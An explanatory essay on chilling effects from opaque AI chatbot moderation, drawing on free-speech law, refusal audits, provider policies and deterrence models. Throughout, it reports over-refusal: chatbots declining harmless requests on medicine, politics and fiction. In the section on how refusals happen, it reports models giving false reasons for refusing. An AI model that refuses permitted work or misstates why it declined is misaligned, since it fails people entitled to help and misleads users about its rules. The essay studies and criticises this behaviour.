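# Chilling effects of opaque AI moderation on what users ask

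## What is a chilling effect, and how could a chatbot cause one?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid doing something they are free to do because they fear or expect a bad outcome. The term comes from American free-speech law, where judges applied it to citizens who kept lawful opinions to themselves for fear of being prosecuted or losing a job. Social scientists have since applied it to much milder cases, such as when someone decides not to type a search term because a company may be keeping a record.

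AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may cause a chilling effect. Their developers design them to refuse some requests, and users often cannot see the rules or predict when the chatbot will apply them. A person whose innocent question resembles a forbidden one may get a refusal and decide not to ask such questions again. It is hard to establish how often this happens because unsent questions leave no record.

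### Origin of the term

According to *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022), the legal scholar Paul Freund used the term in a 1951 article, and the U.S. Supreme Court popularized it over the next fifteen years, often in cases about anti-communist laws. Oklahoma, for instance, required state employees to swear that in the previous five years they had not belonged to any organisation on a federal list of subversive groups. The Court struck down the oath in *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952) because it treated people who had joined such a group innocently like those who had joined knowingly. The word "chill" appears only in a concurring opinion, where Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the oath had "an unmistakable tendency to chill that free play of the spirit" which teachers ought to cultivate. He was worried partly about future teachers who would never come before a court but would grow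 timid about what they joined.

Later opinions explained how the chill works. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which Penney quotes at length, Justice William Brennan reasoned that a harsh Alabama libel rule would silence true criticism along with false. Critics would doubt that they could prove their claims in court, or fear the expense of trying, so they would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". In *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court said an overbroad Louisiana law on subversion created a "danger zone" around protected speech, and that even prosecutions bound to fail would have a chilling effect. In both opinions, much of the chill comes from uncertainty, because people who cannot tell where the legal limit is stay well short of it.

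*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a U.S. Supreme Court case about mail, comes closer to the position of someone typing a question into a chatbot than the cases about speaking and joining. Under a 1962 statute, the Post Office held back unsealed foreign mail that officials had classed as "communist political propaganda" and sent the addressee a card. Anyone who returned the card within 20 days got the item. The Court found this unconstitutional. It thought that making people request the mail in writing was "almost certain to have a deterrent effect", above all on people such as schoolteachers without tenure. In a concurring opinion, Justice Brennan argued that a marketplace of ideas needs buyers, and he defended the right to receive ideas as well as to send them.

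The First Amendment restrains governments, but chatbot providers are mostly private companies. Youn (2013), in *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action*, notes that fear of a boycott or an employer's retaliation can also silence a speaker, but that such private reactions ordinarily raise no constitutional issue. The cases' claim about how people behave therefore carries over to chatbots, but the legal right does not.

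Social scientists study that behaviour under several names. Self-censorship means withholding or changing one's own words or questions when nobody directly prevents them. Calvert (2025), in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, lists job loss, ostracism and violence alongside legal sanctions as prospects that can cause it. Büchi, Festic and Latzer (2022), in *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance*, extend the idea to people who hold back in everyday internet use because they sense that companies or states are collecting their digital traces. Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, surveyed 898 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland about searching for information, voicing opinions and disclosing personal details. Overall, people who were more conscious of data collection, and who expected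 more trouble from it, reported holding back more. A strong felt need to do these things online did not weaken the link, which counts against the assumption that people who really need to know something will ask regardless. However, a single survey cannot establish cause, and Daoust-Braun and colleagues observe that effects in this field tend to be small.

### A nurse, a question and a refusal

Suppose a hospice nurse has a patient whose usual opioid dose no longer controls his pain. She asks a chatbot for the drug's maximum dose, and it replies that it cannot help with that. Her question is routine for her job, but a person planning an overdose might type the same words.

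A chatbot refuses when it does not do what the user asked for reasons of safety or policy, whether it says so or changes the subject. Open refusals are easy to recognise. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a study of chatbots and elections, describes a notice saying that the chatbot cannot respond to the topic and offering Bing search results instead. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, also counts omitted key terms and vague, evasive answers as censorship. A nurse who gets a paragraph of generalities about pain management may not realise that the chatbot has refused her request.

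Refusals can also be very rare on some subjects. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports 40,800 tests on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. The models declined to discuss restricted books in 0.07% of cases, or about 29 times. Mostly they adjusted their warnings and hedges. The results could be different for questions about lethal drugs. Even when a model answers, an added warning might make a nurse wonder whether she should have asked.

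An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that the provider's own rules would allow. Some providers publish those rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier version of the company's rulebook as covering every reason it intended its models to have for refusing. If a rulebook is that complete, any refusal it doesn't support is an over-refusal. The nurse has probably never read it, so she knows only that she did not get an answer, not whether the refusal was a mistake.

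She can now do any of five things, and they leave different traces.

| What the nurse does | What the provider's records hold | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the question and tries again | Both versions | Nothing, though the new wording may be further from what she wanted to know |
| Takes the question to another chatbot, a search engine or a pharmacist | The refused question, then silence | Her follow-up questions, from this provider's data only |
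| Drops this question | The refused question, then silence | Her follow-up questions, from everyone's data, and the answer, from her work |
| Avoids the topic from then on | The refused question, then chats about other things | Every later question she would have put to the chatbot about opioids |
| Stops using the chatbot | The refused question, then an idle account | Every later question she would have put to it, on any subject |

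A missing request is a legitimate request that a user would have sent to a chatbot but did not, because of the chatbot's moderation. The original question is not a missing request, since she sent it. If she drops only that question, the records lose little, perhaps a second attempt and whatever the answer would have led her to ask next. If she avoids the whole topic, they lose much more, because she also never sends questions that she has not yet thought of, including some that the chatbot would have answered readily.

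Taking the question elsewhere is displacement, and how much it matters depends on whether one is counting the provider's loss or the user's. Communication researchers have long treated media as substitutes that compete to meet the same need, as Daoust-Braun and colleagues explain. On that view, the nurse has merely switched sources, and she still asks her question even though it is missing from one company's data. She may be better off, since a pharmacist can look at the patient's chart, or she may end up with a worse source than the one that turned her away. Avoiding the topic or abandoning the chatbot altogether is similarly ambiguous, because the first provider's records would look the same whether she now rings the pharmacist every time or no longer asks anyone.

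A colleague who hears the story may never ask the chatbot such a question, so the records would not contain even a refusal.

### Which requests moderation is meant to stop

Moderation is partly meant to deter people. If a man who wants to poison a relative asks about opioid doses, is refused and gives up, the safeguard has worked. Frederick Schauer, whose 1978 article is still the standard legal account, called the discouragement of unlawful acts "benign deterrence", and Penney likewise treats the lawfulness of the abandoned activity as part of what makes a chilling effect. Of the two abandoned questions, therefore, only the nurse's counts as a missing request.

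Judges who draw this line can test the disputed law against a separate standard, the Constitution. With a chatbot, the company that refuses the request also wrote the rules, so what counts as "legitimate" is contested in at least two kinds of case.

In one kind of case, the right response depends on who is asking. The company usually cannot check whether a user who claims to be a nurse is one. If its chatbot tells everyone who asks about maximum doses, some will use the information to harm themselves or others, but refusing them all would fail every hospice worker who asks. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about the right policy, because they weigh a rare death differently against a common inconvenience, which may be much more serious for a patient in pain.

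The other kind depends on what the rules are for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed among its aims both preventing serious harm and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A chatbot that refuses a harmless request because the answer might embarrass its maker could therefore be following the rules exactly. That would not be over-refusal, even though the user may have had every right to ask. DeepSeek is a starker example, because a question that a Chinese company must not answer can be entirely proper by the standards of the person asking. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* urges researchers to examine whether suppressed content is truly harmful or whether its exclusion serves institutional interests. Any count of missing requests therefore depends on someone's judgement of which requests are legitimate, and the provider's rules alone cannot settle that.

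### Fear and futility

The nurse might stop asking because she fears that the company will flag her account, that her employer will see the chat, or that a record of questions about maximum doses will surface if anyone investigates a patient's death. Or she might stop because she has concluded that asking does not work and that her time is better spent calling the pharmacy.

The legal tradition is almost wholly about fear. Penney summarises the conventional view as self-censorship out of fear of legal punishment or a loss of privacy. Futility fits only the broader definition, under which the expected bad outcome can be as slight as another wasted minute. A nurse who stops asking the chatbot because she expects no useful answer, and picks up the phone instead, has arguably not suffered anything a free-speech lawyer would recognise. But the chatbot still stops receiving her questions, and if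 she doesn't phone anyone, her patient is no better off than if fear had stopped her from asking.

The two motives should lead to different behaviour. A frightened nurse would feel safer with an anonymous account, and she might avoid other companies' chatbots too, since they also keep records. Learning that the chatbot now answers dosing questions would do little to reassure her. If she merely thought asking was pointless, anonymity would make no difference to her. She would try a rival chatbot right away, and return to the first one as soon as she heard that the new version was more helpful.

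In *Lamont*, both inconvenience and fear could have deterred readers. The government argued that returning a card was only an inconvenience. The majority focused on what people might fear from being known to want such mail, and because it was striking down the whole scheme, it didn't need to work out how many readers each had deterred. Researchers who study chatbots do need to separate the reasons people hold back. Much of the evidence on chilling effects comes from surveillance, where the motive is mostly fear, whereas people may chiefly learn from a chatbot's refusal that asking is futile. A finding about one motive is weak evidence about the other, and a survey that asks people only whether they have ever held back a question cannot show which one was responsible.

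### What the records leave out

Providers learn what people want from AI partly through usage data, which records the requests users send. A company can use these records to work out how often its chatbot refused and whether the user wrote again afterwards. The records don't include the question that the nurse thought of a week later but didn't ask. If her account shows no more questions about opioids, the refusal may have discouraged her from asking, but the patient may also have died, or the pharmacist may have answered everything she needed to know.

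Courts have faced the same gap for decades. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), civil rights and anti-war activists sued over dossiers the Army had compiled on protesters. The Supreme Court threw the case out, in part because the plaintiffs had put their names to a lawsuit and so were plainly not chilled, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Chilling Effect*. Anyone the Army had frightened into silence would not have sued. Users who complain in public about a chatbot's refusals pose a similar problem, since many of them are evidently still asking. The Court also held that a "subjective chill" alone is not a harm that lets a person sue. In other cases it has struck down laws on little more than the likelihood that they would deter speech. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, criticizes the Court for never setting out a test for how much a challenger must show.

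Penney told Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that chilling effects are hard to prove because researchers must show what a person would have said or done without the threat. Researchers studying surveillance have made some progress by comparing Wikipedia and search traffic before and after a public shock. A refusal in a private chat is a much smaller event, and outsiders rarely see chatbot traffic.

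Silence is also easy to misread as lack of interest. The Post Office in *Lamont* assumed that people who did not return the card did not want that publication or similar ones in future. Brennan objected that an addressee who ignored the card because he did not care about one pamphlet could lose others he would have liked to read. Likewise, a chatbot company that sees few questions about opioid doses could conclude that nurses have little use for the answers and work on something else.

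## How do chatbots decide what to refuse, and how much can users see or predict?

A chatbot provider can restrict a request in several ways. It may screen the message before the model answers, train the model to decline, screen the finished reply, pass the request to a weaker model, or act against the user's account. Providers combine these measures differently, and users mostly see only the final result. Any of these measures could affect the hospice nurse's question about the maximum dose of an opioid.

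### What happens to a message

A user's question may first reach a classifier, a program separate from the main model that scores text for categories such as violence or self-harm. If a score passes a threshold, the system blocks the message and shows a notice instead of an answer. OpenAI offers outside developers one such classifier, which it calls the moderation endpoint. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) recorded blocks returned to software that queries models directly. GPT-5 sometimes returned an error about limited access "for safety reasons", and DeepSeek returned the words "Content Exists Risk". A user who got either message would know that something had blocked the question, but not which words or which rule triggered the block.

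An input filter can also block a request regardless of who is asking. According to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), Google Photos, which is not a chatbot, blocked users from searching their own pictures for "weed" and "cannabis" even in places where the drug is legal.

If the nurse's question gets past the classifier, the model may still decline to answer. Developers train this behaviour in, largely by having people rate responses for harmfulness and helpfulness, so the model has a learned tendency to refuse rather than a list of banned questions. It refuses in ordinary prose and often gives a reason, which can be false. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a Wikipedia article on the persecution of Uyghurs because of its length, although Dai and colleagues counted more than 380 cases in which it had repeated a longer one. *Are LLMs Stifling Political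 Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a protest flyer against Turkey's president and cited a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It made flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III every time the researchers asked. A false reason can mislead a user more than a bare error message would, because she may believe in a rule that doesn't exist.

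Newer models often give a summary or an edited version in place of a flat refusal, which may be a remedy for some users.

A classifier may also check the reply. Drawing on earlier audits, Dai and colleagues say that ChatGPT's website shows an answer only if the moderation endpoint has not flagged it. If the check runs while the model is still writing, an answer can begin to appear and then stop or vanish. The nurse might take this for a refusal, a bug or a bad connection.

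Anthropic added another possibility with Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. When the system flags a biology question, it switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this a "fallback". The company tells users when its biology and cybersecurity filters cause a switch, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The nurse would then get an answer, perhaps a good one, with a notice that her question had triggered a filter.

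Anthropic at first did not tell users when it limited Claude's help with building frontier language models. Nobody could have discovered the limit from a single chat. Outsiders learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a model. The software developer Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly move to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, as Willison later reported. A user who has read about the hidden limit could reasonably wonder whether some other mediocre answer is deliberate too.

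Providers can also act against the user, not just the message. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the moderation policies of 14 generative AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. The policies were collected in September and December 2024, so some details may have changed. Five providers tied penalties such as suspension specifically to the content a user tried to generate, and three said they send warnings. Seven described automated detection, and five said that staff may review what users type or receive. OpenAI also said it reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Users can see when they are warned or banned, but they can't learn from a policy whether anyone has actually read their questions, even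 if it discloses that staff may do so.

The policies described prohibited content fairly thoroughly but gave little detail on enforcement. Gao and colleagues found the rules spread across 44 web pages, and the descriptions of how filters work were often vague. Adobe's guidelines for its image generator, Firefly, referred only to "available technologies, vendors, or processes". Only five of the 14 providers clearly explained how to appeal without taking legal action, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions, not blocked messages. The image tool DreamStudio advised users unhappy with a blurred picture to try another prompt.

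That advice is awkward because all 14 providers also forbade users to get around their restrictions. A nurse who rewords a refused question in good faith is doing roughly what DreamStudio recommended, but an automated system might classify her rewording as an attempt to defeat the filter.

### Why refusals are hard to predict

Even a user who had read every policy could not predict how a chatbot would handle a borderline question. Much of the evidence for this comes from AI Watchman, a monitoring system that Dai and colleagues built. They matched 421 social and political topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center's research list and 20 from work on Chinese censorship, to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Every two weeks the system prompts each model to repeat each page word for word. Few people use a chatbot this way, but because encyclopedia articles are inoffensive and the request is always the same,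 a refusal probably has something to do with the subject.

Chance is part of the explanation, because a language model chooses each word partly at random and may answer a prompt once but refuse it the next time. When Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the page "Anti-abortion movements" 100 times, it refused 75 times, though it had never refused that page in the regular runs. It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused "Skilled worker". They suggest that the model is least consistent when a text lies near the boundary of what it has learned to refuse. If so, chance matters most for questions like the nurse's, which resemble forbidden ones. At a refusal rate of 75%, a person who asked twice would have about a 44% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.75²), assuming the attempts are independent, but a person who stopped after one refusal wouldn't learn that the model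 sometimes answers.

Over the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated and sometimes refused 173 of the pages (5.6%). GPT-5 did the same with 62 pages, and DeepSeek in English with only seven. Some of these reversals may reflect changes to the models rather than chance.

AI Watchman detected changes in refusals that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In the first week of September, GPT-5 went from refusing no abortion pages to refusing 20% of them, as Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication. The samples were small, and GPT-5's 20% consisted of two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". After repeated tests, Dai and colleagues concluded that abortion-related refusals had probably increased, but they could only speculate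 about the cause. Whatever the cause, a question that was answered in August could be refused in September without warning to the user.

Complaints about Gemini in August 2026 show how little users can find out about why a chatbot refuses. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), published on The AI Downside, a site that collects criticisms of AI, attributes the problem to an app update from around 26 August. Users said that Gemini now blocked fiction that mentioned blood, and that it had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's rating in Google's Play Store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. Google's release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models".

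The late-August update cannot have started the trouble, because Israel Hayom's *Is Google deliberately dumbing down Gemini* (2026) had already reported on 6 August that users thought Google had tightened its safety systems. The same users also complained of stricter usage quotas, elementary errors, answers that stopped in mid-sentence and requests that went to smaller models, so some of what people took for moderation may have been faults or cost-cutting. The complaints are therefore weak evidence that Google changed its rules, though they are good evidence that some users believed Gemini had become stricter.

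Wording can make a difference too, down to a single noun. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation classifiers on text about nine groups, such as women, non-Christians and disabled people. They looked only at text that ought to have passed, and for each group they calculated

*wrongful flags for the group (as a share of its acceptable texts) ÷ wrongful flags overall (as a share of all acceptable texts)*

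A result of 2 means that the classifier wrongly flagged acceptable text about that group twice as often as acceptable text in general. Most of the classifiers scored 2 or higher for at least one group. When the researchers used Claude as a filter on a collection of mostly film and television plots, it wrongly flagged about 25% of the acceptable texts about men, compared with 8% of the collection as a whole.

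Plots about men may simply contain more violence, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the word "man". A second dataset controls for this better by putting different identity terms into the same short phrases. On those phrases, the OpenAI classifier wrongly flagged LGBT terms at 3.6 times the overall rate and almost never flagged terms for most other groups. Proebsting and colleagues also found that the mistakes followed stereotypes, with classifiers more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hate. If a chatbot uses such a filter, a disabled person asking an ordinary question about medication might be blocked when the nurse would not be. The study tested the filters on their own, so how often this happens to chatbot users is unknown.

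A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy. Neither reply is a refusal, but someone who asks in only one language would not know that the answer differs in the other.

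Finally, users cannot predict what a chatbot will refuse from what they have learned about another chatbot or another subject. In AI Watchman's results, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and GPT-4.1 3.9%. On topics that are sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31% and GPT-5 0.4%. GPT-4.1 was especially likely to refuse pages about American political figures, and refused pages about Joe Biden most often.

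The Oversight Board found similar differences with realistic requests. In March 2026 its researchers put seven requests to ten models from six companies, repeating each one five times. They asked for protest flyers, limericks, yes-or-no opinions and material about violence, aimed at leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% about the permissive ones. The researchers wrote in English from an internet address in Australia, where none of those countries' laws apply.

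The cause of the gap is uncertain. It could come from the training data, deliberate restrictions or a general caution about protests that might endanger someone. The models refused opinion requests at the same rate for both groups, 41%, and refused almost every request about violence. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate for flyers and limericks despite its free press and open elections, so harsh speech laws cannot fully explain the gap. The Oversight Board queried the models directly, with the cloud companies' optional filters switched off, so people who use the ordinary apps may see different rates.

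Across five repetitions of each request, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to produce a flyer against China's president all five times and one against Taiwan's president four times. For Japan's former prime minister, it complied three times. A user who asked once about each leader could not have worked out this pattern, and the models' own explanations would not have helped.

### Has over-refusal fallen?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want fewer needless refusals. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told its models to assume users are reasonable and to avoid overly restrictive responses to harmless requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, treats excessive caution as just as real a risk as harmfulness. It says that declining to help has drawbacks even when it is justified.

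The companies have arguably made progress. GPT-5 refused less than a third as many Wikipedia pages as GPT-4.1. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, dated 1 September, also found that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that a revised filter had cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It expected the improvement to show in everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, which suggests that the old filter had been catching many such questions.

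Much of the drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may reflect how GPT-5 handles long passages rather than which subjects it will discuss. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the two rates are roughly 1.2% and 1.1%. Not all of them should be excluded, however, because Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason. AI Watchman's count also leaves out replies that only appear to comply, such as summaries and redacted versions, which became more common with GPT-5.

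Anthropic's low figures have a different limitation, because the company ran its September tests of harmless requests on Mythos 5.1, a version with looser safeguards reserved for vetted customers. The public gets Fable 5.1, the same model with extra classifiers for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The tests can show that the model itself seldom refuses harmless requests, but they don't count the ones those classifiers block. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity classifiers will still block "some benign or borderline uses", though fewer than when Fable 5 came out.

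Progress has not been steady across models either. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, it reported that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on security-related coding tests, but also refused more harmless ones. Stricter training had made the model somewhat safer but less useful to legitimate users, as it usually does.

Averages also hide which users are most affected. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Interconnects that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes more trouble in outside tests. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

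*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the broad filters by arguing that Anthropic would not have released Fable without them. Everyone would then have used Opus 100% of the time, rather than the 5% or so that a typical user might see. That is a good argument for the typical user, but a microbiologist in June may have been using Opus close to 100% of the time either way, so the August update probably mattered far more to her than any change in the average.

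## Why would fear make people avoid questions they are allowed to ask?

Legal scholars usually explain this avoidance as a response to mistakes by authorities. An official may punish someone who has followed the rules, so people who want to be safe avoid even some things the rules allow. A newer explanation, which relies less on calculation, is that people who feel watched or unsure conform to whatever seems normal. The difference matters for chatbots because a refusal carries almost no penalty.

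### Fear of a mistaken penalty

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the first full version of the older explanation. In Penney's account of the argument, the law deters people with the threat of fines, imprisonment, damages or the loss of a government benefit. People know that courts sometimes get cases wrong. Even someone who is certain that her conduct is lawful "must, if rational, consider the possibility that a court will find otherwise". Defending herself could also be expensive. A mistake becomes more likely as her conduct gets closer to what the rule forbids, so she keeps further away than the rule requires.

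This account doesn't assume that people are timid or confused. Even a perfectly clear rule would chill lawful conduct if courts misapplied it. The hospice nurse who wants to know an opioid's maximum dose is in a worse position, because she hasn't read the chatbot's rules and the chatbot may also misapply them.

*On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) presents formal models in which mistaken penalties discourage harmless acts as well as harmful ones. In such a model, a person does something harmless only if it is worth more to her than the chance of a mistaken penalty multiplied by the size of that penalty. A small chance of a large penalty can therefore deter her more than a near-certain inconvenience. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that her question will get her fired from a job she values at $80,000. Her expected loss is $8. If her time is worth $40 an hour,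 a certain refusal that wastes half a minute costs her about 33 cents.

It is much harder to say how many people reason this way. Kendrick, in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*, accepts the intuition that people speak less when a penalty is more likely, but warns that even good instincts about when chilling occurs may be wrong.

### When uncertainty makes people bolder

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed mathematically that uncertainty about where a limit lies can make people either more or less careful. Later scholars credit the finding to the pair's 1986 article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

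Suppose a newspaper columnist is deciding how harshly to criticise a mayor, on a scale from 0 to 10. She gains one point for each step, but loses seven if she goes past a limit that a court sets later. The limit averages 5 in every row of the table, and only her knowledge of it changes.

| What the columnist knows about the limit | Her best choice | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 5 | 5 | 5 |
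| It is 4, 5 or 6, each equally likely | 4 | 4 |
| It is any whole number from 0 to 10, each equally likely | 10 | About 3.6 |

When she knows the limit, she goes right up to it. When she is slightly unsure, moving from 4 to 5 gains her one point but adds a one-in-three chance of losing seven, so she stops at 4. When she has no idea, each step adds only a one-in-eleven chance of losing seven. That is an average loss of about 0.64 points, less than the one point she gains, so she may as well write everything she thinks. Her decision depends on how much one more step raises her risk, not on how high the risk already is.

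In Calfee and Craswell's main version, the penalty grows with the harm. Let L be the harm the person must pay for if a court holds her liable, and F the chance that it does. L′ and F′ are the amounts by which each rises with one more step. At the level of conduct that would be best for society, her incentive to go further is

*(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L*

The first term is the extra harm she can expect not to pay for, because the court may not hold her liable. The second is the added risk of having to pay full damages. She goes too far if the first is larger and is too careful if the second is larger.

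Calfee and Craswell found that people could be too careful even if courts were equally likely to set the limit too strictly or too leniently, and that a dislike of risk makes them more careful still. The excess caution comes from the jump in the penalty at the limit. If someone who slightly oversteps is penalized only for the slight excess, the second term disappears, and people no longer have that reason to stay well within the limit.

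The court acts after the columnist has published, whereas a chatbot's refusal withholds the answer. If a chatbot user who overstepped simply got nothing, her best choices in the three rows would be 5, then 4, then either 5 or 6. She would no longer abandon caution in the last row, but she would still ask for more there than if she were only slightly unsure. The most unpredictable chatbot therefore doesn't necessarily have the strongest chilling effect.

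Uncertainty can also hurt people without changing their behaviour much. Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a rational company may comply slightly more or slightly less when a standard becomes vaguer, but runs a greater risk of the regulator's disapproval either way. This helps explain why some large companies will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. Similarly, a chatbot user could resent unpredictable refusals but keep asking as before.

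### A model of who holds back

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, modelled the choice between speaking freely and staying safe. Their model has one authority, which could be a government, an employer or a social media platform, and many individuals. It uses five quantities:

- **Desired dissent**, from 0 to 1, is how much dissent a person would like to express.
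- **Boldness** is how much she minds expressing less than she would like.
- **Tolerance**, from 0 to 1, is the most dissent that the authority lets pass.
- **Severity** is the size of the punishment for going beyond that.
- **Surveillance**, from 0 to 1, is the chance that the authority notices even the mildest act. Stronger dissent is easier to notice, so the full chance is *surveillance + (1 − surveillance) × dissent expressed*.

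In the simplest case, every offence that the authority notices brings the same punishment. Let tolerance be 0.3, severity 1, boldness 2 and surveillance 0.5. A person whose desired dissent is 0.6 has an 80% chance of punishment if she speaks her mind, which is an expected loss of 0.8. Toning herself down to 0.3 costs her only 0.6 (her boldness times the 0.3 she gives up), so she holds back. A person whose desired dissent is 0.9 expects to lose 0.95 by speaking and 1.2 by holding back, so she speaks. The two losses are equal at

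*(boldness × tolerance + surveillance × severity) ÷ (boldness − (1 − surveillance) × severity)*

which here is 1.1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.73. The next table shows what happens when surveillance or severity changes.

| Surveillance | Severity | Desired dissent of those who hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 to about 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.35 |
| Any level | 1.4 | Everyone above 0.3 |

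In this example, doubling surveillance silences only a few more people, while raising the punishment by 40% silences everyone who wants to go beyond the limit. At the original severity, people with moderate wishes hold back and the most determined carry on. If chatbot users behaved like this, a company would see many bland questions and some very pointed ones, with few in between.

The pattern reverses if the punishment grows with the offence. Small offences are then worth the risk, and people with the strongest wishes tone themselves down. With boldness 1, severity 1 and surveillance 0.5, they would go no higher than 0.65, compared with 0.3 under a flat punishment.

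Daymude and colleagues also prove that an authority can always silence a population completely by tolerating no dissent, detecting all of it and threatening a severe enough punishment. Everyone then complies, so the authority never has to punish anyone. A company therefore cannot conclude from a low number of bans that few of its users are afraid of being banned.

The model needs several changes before it fits a chatbot. "Dissent" has to become the sensitivity of a question, or how closely it resembles questions the chatbot refuses. The company's systems receive every message, so "surveillance" has to mean the chance that a classifier flags the message or an employee reads it. People who tone down a protest are still protesting, but a nurse who tones down her question may get general advice about pain relief, which is no use to her. She can also ring a pharmacist instead, while nobody in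 the model can go elsewhere. Finally, the authority in the model wants as little dissent as possible, while a chatbot company wants people to ask its chatbot questions.

A deeper mismatch is that the authority never punishes anyone who stays within its tolerance, so everyone who holds back wanted to do something it forbids. The model therefore has no over-refusal and, strictly, no chilling effect. One way to add a chilling effect is to let people misjudge the limit, since Daymude and colleagues find that their results also hold for people who have only rough estimates of the authority's policy. Suppose users believe that tolerance is 0.2 when it is really 0.3. With the other numbers as in the first row of the table, those who want to ask at levels between 0.2 and 0.6 now hold back. The ones below 0.3 are giving up questions that the chatbot would have answered. But people between 0.6 and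 0.73, who used to hold back, now go ahead, because retreating to 0.2 would mean giving up too much. Overestimating a chatbot's strictness could thus lead some users to hold back questions and others to defy the limit.

### Conformity instead of calculation

Penney doubts that people make such calculations. He argues that most people know little about the law, and that psychology experiments have repeatedly found that they do not weigh risks and benefits as deterrence theory assumes. The effects of deterrence on crime are "modest to negligible", according to one research review he cites. In his later interview with Hendrix, he said the theory is weakened but "not fully discredited", because it can hold under quite specific conditions.

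But most of that evidence concerns people tempted to commit crimes. A law-abiding nurse with a professional licence may be far easier to frighten than a burglar, especially when she only has to give up asking a question.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2025) offers a conformity theory instead. It holds that people facing a threat or an unclear situation look for the accepted way to behave and adopt it, sometimes without noticing. They may fall silent, say something more acceptable, or, where abuse is normal, become more abusive. A chatbot user who conforms might still ask her question but first explain that she is a nurse asking only for professional reasons.

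Penney told Hendrix that four factors strengthen the chilling effect. The first is observation, since people who know that someone is watching tend to follow the norms of the group they identify with. The second is uncertainty about the law, data collection or what a company does. The third is personalization, meaning how closely a threat is aimed at a particular person or group. Penney considers personal threats the most chilling of all. The fourth is the power and authority of whoever makes the threat.

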